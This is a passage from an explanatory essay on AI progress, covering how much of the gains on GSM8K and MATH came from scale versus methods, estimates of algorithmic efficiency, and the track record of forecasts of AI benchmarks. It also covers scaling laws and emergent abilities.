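Many of these techniques worked best, or only, on large models. Another possible interpretation is therefore that the models' ability came from their size, and better prompts, text and voting only brought it out. The GSM8K results support this interpretation much better than the MATH results do.

| Stage, on GSM8K | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
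|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, with written-out steps | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% |
| Minerva | 16.2% | 52.4% | 58.8% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 28.4% | 68.5% | 78.5% |

On grade-school problems, going from the smallest PaLM to the largest added 52 points, while training on mathematical text added only two to the largest model. The science and mathematics subjects of MMLU show a similar pattern. Size raised PaLM's score from 22.0% to 58.7%, and mathematical text raised the largest model's score by another five points. Mathematical text mattered more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the smallest Minerva model, which was trained on such text, scored 14.1% and beat a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. Grade-school problems need little specialized knowledge, and a large general model had probably picked up most of it already, but competition problems use notation and methods that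 are rare in ordinary text.

The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of the mathematical text, because the largest model trained on much less of it than the others. The largest model trained on 26 billion tokens in this stage and the smallest on 164 billion.

The MATH score also cannot be divided cleanly between model size and training text, because size helped more when a model had trained on mathematical text. Increasing the size from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to PaLM's score and 20 to Minerva's. To see what size had contributed, Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at 216 problems on which only one of the two smaller Minerva models had reached the correct answer by a clear vote. The 62-billion-parameter model was right on 201 of them and the 8-billion-parameter model on 15. In the 201 cases, the smaller model's mistakes were mostly faulty reasoning (82) and faulty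 calculation (70). More mathematical text would not necessarily have fixed these mistakes, since both models had already trained on over 100 billion tokens in the training stage that used such text.

A more general argument for scale is that some algorithmic improvements depend on it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) defines scale-dependent improvements as those with little or no benefit at small amounts of training compute and a growing benefit at larger ones. The main example is the Transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷. Gundlach's team extrapolated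 to a factor of about 91 at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017, so most of the advantage would not have appeared without larger training runs.

The benefit of Chinchilla's rule also grows with compute. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 166 times larger trained on 6 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase each about 32 times. The two rules differ more as compute budgets grow, so the correction helped more in 2022 than it would have in 2019.

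*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in the debate over Gundlach's results, objects that his team removed and tested only six techniques. It lists many newer ones from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including designs that use only a small part of the network for each token. These models came out well after 2022, so the objection matters more for recent progress than for the GPT-3 and PaLM period.

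Scale was necessary for many of the gains, and it was probably the largest single cause of those on GSM8K. But it cannot explain why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of compute, or why Minerva outperformed PaLM models of the same size.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers have since tried to measure such improvements with a single number, usually how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this ratio the compute efficiency gain. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, the gain is twofold.

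Estimating the gain over several years requires a measure of capability that outlasts individual benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and chose the values that best reproduced the scores:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

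A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute *F*:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

Here *k* measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and *b* now stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the models differ in compute but share the same methods, much like the three sizes of PaLM. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

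$$e^{0.297 / 0.168} \approx 6$$

These estimates are very uncertain. The three families gave central estimates of improvement by factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the Transformer results contradict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this but did not have enough data to test it in detail.

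Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much scale mattered. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half. Their range for that contribution is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share due to methods could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put the gain at about 4.5-fold a year on practical tasks such as software engineering, but somewhat under threefold on loss alone. Improvements such as InstructGPT's training count toward the larger figure but hardly at all toward the smaller one, because they come after a model has learned to predict text.

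Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on this difference in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the best models then available. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the very largest models could be exceptions.

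The limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 40 times PaLM's compute. At the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, four years of better methods would help as much as multiplying compute by about 1,300, far more than the 40-fold increase. At the low end of their range, better methods would help less than that increase.

Kaplan's data also show capability rising while loss barely changed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, an OpenAI model trained extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. But o3 scored 149 on the index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because they measure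 loss on different text and the index combines results from different test setups. The three Sonnet models come from one developer, so they are better evidence that training after the initial stage can raise capability by itself.

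## Forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

Starting in 2021, several groups collected probabilistic forecasts of AI benchmark scores. These forecasts are the best record of how surprising the gains were, and to whom, because they were written down before the results were known. Once people know a result, they easily come to believe they expected it.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. For a quantity such as a test score, the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values. The median is the value the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, so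 a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss about one time in ten.

Forecasting tournaments grade answers with the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

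$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the one before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

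The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 2.3 for an outcome given 10% and 4.6 for one given 1%, so confident errors raise the score sharply. A language model's loss is the same penalty averaged over tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each actual token.

Superforecasters are people who consistently beat their peers in forecasting tournaments. They make up about 1.5% of the volunteers who took part. Most of their practice was on geopolitics, and nobody knew in 2021 whether their skill would carry over to machine learning.

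### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. That month, forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

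| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognizing pictures that an attacker has subtly altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

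The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They forecast a score of 52% for June 2025, which Google's Minerva nearly reached three years early.

In 2021 Steinhardt wrote that the forecast for 2025 "still just seems wild to me" and that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd. This is a well-informed guess, since hardly any researchers had recorded a prediction that anyone could check.

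Progress in resisting adversarial attacks was slower than the forecasters expected, so they had not underestimated progress in every area of machine learning. Steinhardt worried that robustness, a safety property, was lagging while capabilities advanced quickly.

Four questions are a small sample. If the results were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss two or more out of four about 5% of the time. But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores. The size of the MATH error is better evidence than the number of misses.

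### A deadline, a small prize and a narrow curve

Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the questions closed. Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. Had Google waited a day, the record would have been about 7%, and a forecast that people now cite as an underestimate would have been slightly too high. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low. The same forecasters predicted 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, and Minerva scored well above both.

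Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, because it capped the spread of the probability curve on some questions. This may have mattered on MMLU, where the result was 10.4 points above the forecast. The 90% interval of a normal curve reaches that far with a standard deviation of only 6.3 points. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who took part, had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his own interval.

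The cap on forecast width is a poor explanation for the miss on MATH. To include 50.3% in its 90% interval, a bell curve centered on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of nearly 23 points, and it would then put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. Forecasters needed a lopsided curve, with most of the probability at low scores and a long tail toward high ones. Lifland had not used the full width he was allowed on MATH. He thought he would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, but that 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

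The forecasters may also have been careless. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was $80 per benchmark, spread over four years of predictions. But a better-paid group with a better interface also failed to foresee the jump. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group he picked for its good record and its interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members used software that accepted a curve of any shape. Minerva's score of 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, which means they had seen about a 75% chance that the record would still be lower than that in 2026.

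Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, examined his mistakes in *personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models, and had paid too little attention to how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

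After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, about eight years before his revised date.

### The second year

Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to put their predictions on record, and did so himself on July 17, 2022. He and his research group spent an hour on these forecasts. For June 2023, his median forecast on MATH was 73%, with an 80% chance of a score between 55% and 90%. His median on MMLU was 82%. Crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were similar.

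He combined several methods to forecast the MATH score. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, and continuing at that rate would have given 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He then listed possible improvements with a rough value for each, such as 8 points for a better method than majority voting and 5 for more mathematical text, which also gave about 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Finally, he moved the result up a little, toward the Metaculus forecast.

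The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were close to the middle. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts this round as another underestimate.

The Hypermind crowd did less well. Its median for MATH was reasonable, at 64.1% in July, but on MMLU it was 72.5%, and the result again fell far outside its range. Steinhardt had pointed out the problem in public a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU and Chinchilla 54.9%, and these are 19 of the 57 subjects. Using Minerva for those and Chinchilla for the rest would add

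$$(75.0 - 54.9) \times \tfrac{19}{57} = 6.7$$

points to Chinchilla's 67.5%, for a total of 74.2%. The crowd's median for the following summer was therefore lower than what two existing models could have scored together.

In his 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, and found that some of his errors had canceled out. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. He had expected gains from a better and larger model and from improved chain-of-thought methods. But he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text, which raises scores further. He had also not considered that the new record-holder might train on less mathematical text than the previous one, Minerva, whose largest model had used about 17 times as much.

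The rules of the question also affected the result, and a forecaster who understood the technology could still have missed by 10 points by misreading them. The same GPT-4 project had a method of choosing among solutions that beat majority voting by about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules excluded. Weeks after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code, but the rules also excluded such tools because the human contestants had worked without calculators.

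The gain on MMLU came mainly from GPT-4 being a larger and better-trained model, as Steinhardt had predicted. One participant in the forecasting contests later said they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public and had skipped the MMLU question for that reason. Outsiders find progress hard to predict partly because some of the relevant information is unpublished.

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself highest and Hypermind's forecasters lowest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this as a reason to score different kinds of forecasters on questions six months to two years ahead before trusting any of them about the more distant future. The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and researchers who volunteer a public prediction may be better forecasters than those who don't. The second round was also easier in one respect,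 because everyone had just seen Minerva.

### The persuasion tournament

A larger comparison of superforecasters and specialists, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was under way in the same months. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

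The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test that uses long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
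| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The difference between the two groups' logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. Across these four questions, the experts' probabilities were typically 2.8 times as high as the superforecasters'.

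Some of the gap on MATH arose because many superforecasters had evidently not heard of Minerva, while the experts had. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 score at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They raised their numbers considerably by October, and at least one forecaster cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again, but even the final forecasts were too low.

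Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on the AI questions may therefore come as much from enthusiasm for their subject as from knowledge of it.

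Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. This comparison covers all 38 questions, so it does not measure AI forecasting specifically. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and assuming no change works very well for those. It would have worked very badly for MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this combined forecast beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the method that continues the current trend.

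### What AI researchers expected

Surveys reach far more specialists than tournaments do, but most of their questions are about events too far in the future to score. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for their predictions, which they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They had asked about a quarter as many people nearly the same questions in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another group in 2016.

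In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. The 2022 forecast moved that date one year earlier, to 2060, and the 2023 forecast moved it another thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

A large revision is a sign that forecasters were surprised. If they expect that next year's news will probably make them choose an earlier date, they should choose an earlier date now. A well-informed group's revisions should therefore be as likely to move the date later as earlier, and should usually be small when little has happened. A shift of thirteen years implies that researchers in 2022 did not expect what they saw over the following year.

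Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than forecasts for the distant goal. Predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11, and the average shift was one year.

The wording of the questions also had a large effect. Respondents asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. The forecast date was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for the automation of all occupations, though the two sound almost the same. These gaps are larger than the thirteen-year revision, so the dates deserve little trust. The revision is more reliable, because the researchers asked both kinds of question in both years. Even the 34-year estimate from 2023 was earlier than the combined estimate from 2022. The 2023 survey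 covered authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this changed the answers much.

The same survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort by researchers would have slowed it least. The answers for different inputs were fairly close, and unusually many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. Still, a group inclined to credit cheaper computing was poorly prepared to expect a gain like Minerva's, most of which came from its training text and from voting among its sampled answers.

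The respondents expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 years. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey that the AI Digest, an explainer website, ran around the end of 2024 makes it easier to judge whether forecasters learned from 2022. It asked for predictions about the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 people. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

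| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

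These forecasts were far better than those of 2021. The forecasters correctly expected large gains on every benchmark. About 81% of their 684 intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the figure for that benchmark may be based on the lower score.) With only five outcomes, some of this accuracy could be due to luck.

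Most of the forecasters were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the rest.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still forecasting the FrontierMath record, which then jumped from 2% to about 24%. Those who answered before the announcement guessed far too low and those who answered after it somewhat too high, though the overall median was almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected 88%, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. A few weeks later, OpenAI audited the benchmark and found enough faulty tasks to put the realistic ceiling at about 84%, so the forecasters may have misjudged the test rather than the models.

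The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

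Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in that survey. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and, like the others, badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed the predictions that August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

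Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, which meant solving its hardest problem, an outcome she had given an 80% chance. She had given only a 20% chance to an AI writing a paper fit for a top journal. That summer's theorems seemed good enough to her, but others doubted that AI agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. Models had also finished two Pokémon games, but she was unsure whether an AI could yet organize a child's birthday party, and it clearly could not organize a wedding.

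Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate, since they imply that about one of the five harder tasks should be done by December. Her clearest error was a numerical forecast that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. By early March, this already seemed too cautious. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

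The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

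AI Futures Project forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change and somewhat more confidence.

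Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that around 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

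This is weaker evidence of a failed forecast than the MATH result, because the speed-up is an estimate rather than a measured test score. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the factor were 1.3 and the same share of it were due to AI, the AI speed-up would be only about 1.2. But the group's errors are no longer all in the same direction, since it expected too much of 2025 and, if METR is right, too little of 2026. Bettors who had watched image generators improve rapidly in 2022 also expected too much when they predicted another such jump within a year.

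### Wrong trends, narrow ranges and selected questions

A forecast can fail because its median is wrong or because the interval around it is too narrow. Correcting the median requires a better understanding of what drives progress, but forecasters can widen the interval to reflect their ignorance without learning anything more about AI.

Experts in the persuasion tournament and Steinhardt made similar median forecasts of the 2024 MATH score, 80% and 80.7%, but the experts' 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. A calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being exceeded. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, which had a year's more information, gave the score a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of exceeding Steinhardt's. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

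Practice does not completely eliminate overconfidence. Lifland was ninth on the overall Metaculus ranking when he reviewed his record in 2022. Almost none of his yes-or-no forecasts below 5% or above 95% had turned out wrong, but when he predicted quantities, too many results fell in the tails of his probability distributions. Those questions covered many subjects besides AI, so he was overconfident about quantities in general. The error in the MATH forecast came from both this overconfidence and a wrong idea of the trend.

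Looking back, Evans suggested that forecasters in 2021 had reason to be uncertain about progress on MATH. Researchers had tried only a few models and methods on it, and all had scored so low that nobody could tell how close they were to succeeding. He thought this justified giving even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. A forecaster could have done this, kept the median at 12.7% and still lost far fewer points under a logarithmic score.

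The choice of questions also makes the forecasting record look more one-sided than it was. The best score on a benchmark can never fall, so when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could turn out at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Researchers tend to write benchmarks that current models fail, so many forecasts start from a similarly low score, and the average error will lean toward underestimation even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

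People also retell the surprising cases more often. The MATH forecast comes up often in discussions of AI progress, while the video recognition forecast, which was off by 2.3 points, rarely does. Lifland cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters had instead overestimated progress. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that set, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that evidence.

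Choosing a set of questions years ahead and scoring all of them avoids this second bias, but it requires a long wait. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023.

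## Scaling experiments: predictable averages and unpredictable skills

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had little evidence besides published scores. A developer can also train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to a much larger model. This method predicts loss, the average error in predicting text, very accurately, but it predicts scores on particular tests much less reliably. Researchers disagree about how much of that unreliability comes from the models and how much from the scoring rules.

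### The curve for loss

When developers train models of different sizes on the same amount of text, the loss falls along a regular curve. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write it as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and the other values come from fitting the curve to the results. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla takes the same form if the amount of text stays fixed, so *L*∞ includes the loss due to limited training text as well as the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself.

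The second term is a power law, so every tenfold increase in size multiplies it by the same factor. If *α* were 0.1, the factor would be 0.79. A model ten times larger would then remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and a model a hundred times larger would remove 37% of it. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this term is a straight line that a developer can extend to sizes nobody has trained. Similar lines describe the effects of more text and more compute, as long as size, text and compute are all sufficient. Ganguli and colleagues compare the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits what the others can do.

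Researchers have traced such curves across a more than ten-million-fold range of scale, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. OpenAI used one to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text overall. By Bowman's account, the forecast was accurate and relied on small models that used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed.

This reliability made very expensive training runs easier to justify. A company could be confident that a larger model would predict text better, and better prediction usually comes with better average performance across many tasks. But the company was, in Bowman's words, "buying a mystery box", because it could not tell which tasks would improve, or when.

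### Three jumps in test scores

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that large models have a highly predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. They gave three examples in which scores stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then rose.

| Task and models | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
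| MMLU, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing scores 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The loss can fall smoothly despite such jumps because it averages over many kinds of text. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day, which is harder to predict.

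Two of the jumps are hard to interpret because there were large gaps in size between the models. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind had no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion, so the scores may have climbed steadily across those gaps. Google's two largest programming models differed in size by only a factor of two, which makes that jump more convincing, but it was just seven points. Still, a developer who had trained only the smaller GPT-3 models would have had little reason to expect the largest to score 80% on addition.

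Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so it may have skills that nobody has tested. They tried two uses for which nobody had designed the models. In one experiment, larger models were better at recommending items to people, with very little training data for the purpose. In the other, the researchers gave models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime. They believed that nobody should use a language model for this, but they chose the task because a model could acquire a harmful ability of this kind while its developer was measuring something else. Forecasters cannot predict such a skill by extending a curve, because they have no earlier scores for it.

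### What "emergent" means

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of jumps like these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it.

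One of their cases shows how easily researchers can misread a score at chance level. Word in Context is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was the cause, since a GPT model reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Chinchilla also failed the test. PaLM then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, even though it reads in one direction like GPT-3.

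The model size at which an ability appears depends on how the model is trained, so a claim such as "this skill needs 100 billion parameters" applies only to the training methods of a particular year. On 14 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better. Fine-tuning to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Another team soon got a similar effect with 11 billion, and OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model, also trained to follow instructions, had 1.3 billion.

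### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the scoring rule gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

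| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model's mistakes fall from five to two between the first and second rows, but its score reaches only 11%. Its score rises by 55 points between the third row and the last, even though its mistakes fall by less than one.

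The link to scaling laws takes one more step. A token's loss is −ln *p*, so *p* is *e* raised to minus the loss. If the loss on these tokens follows a power law, the chance of getting all *k* tokens right is

$$\text{accuracy} = p^k = \exp\left(-k\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

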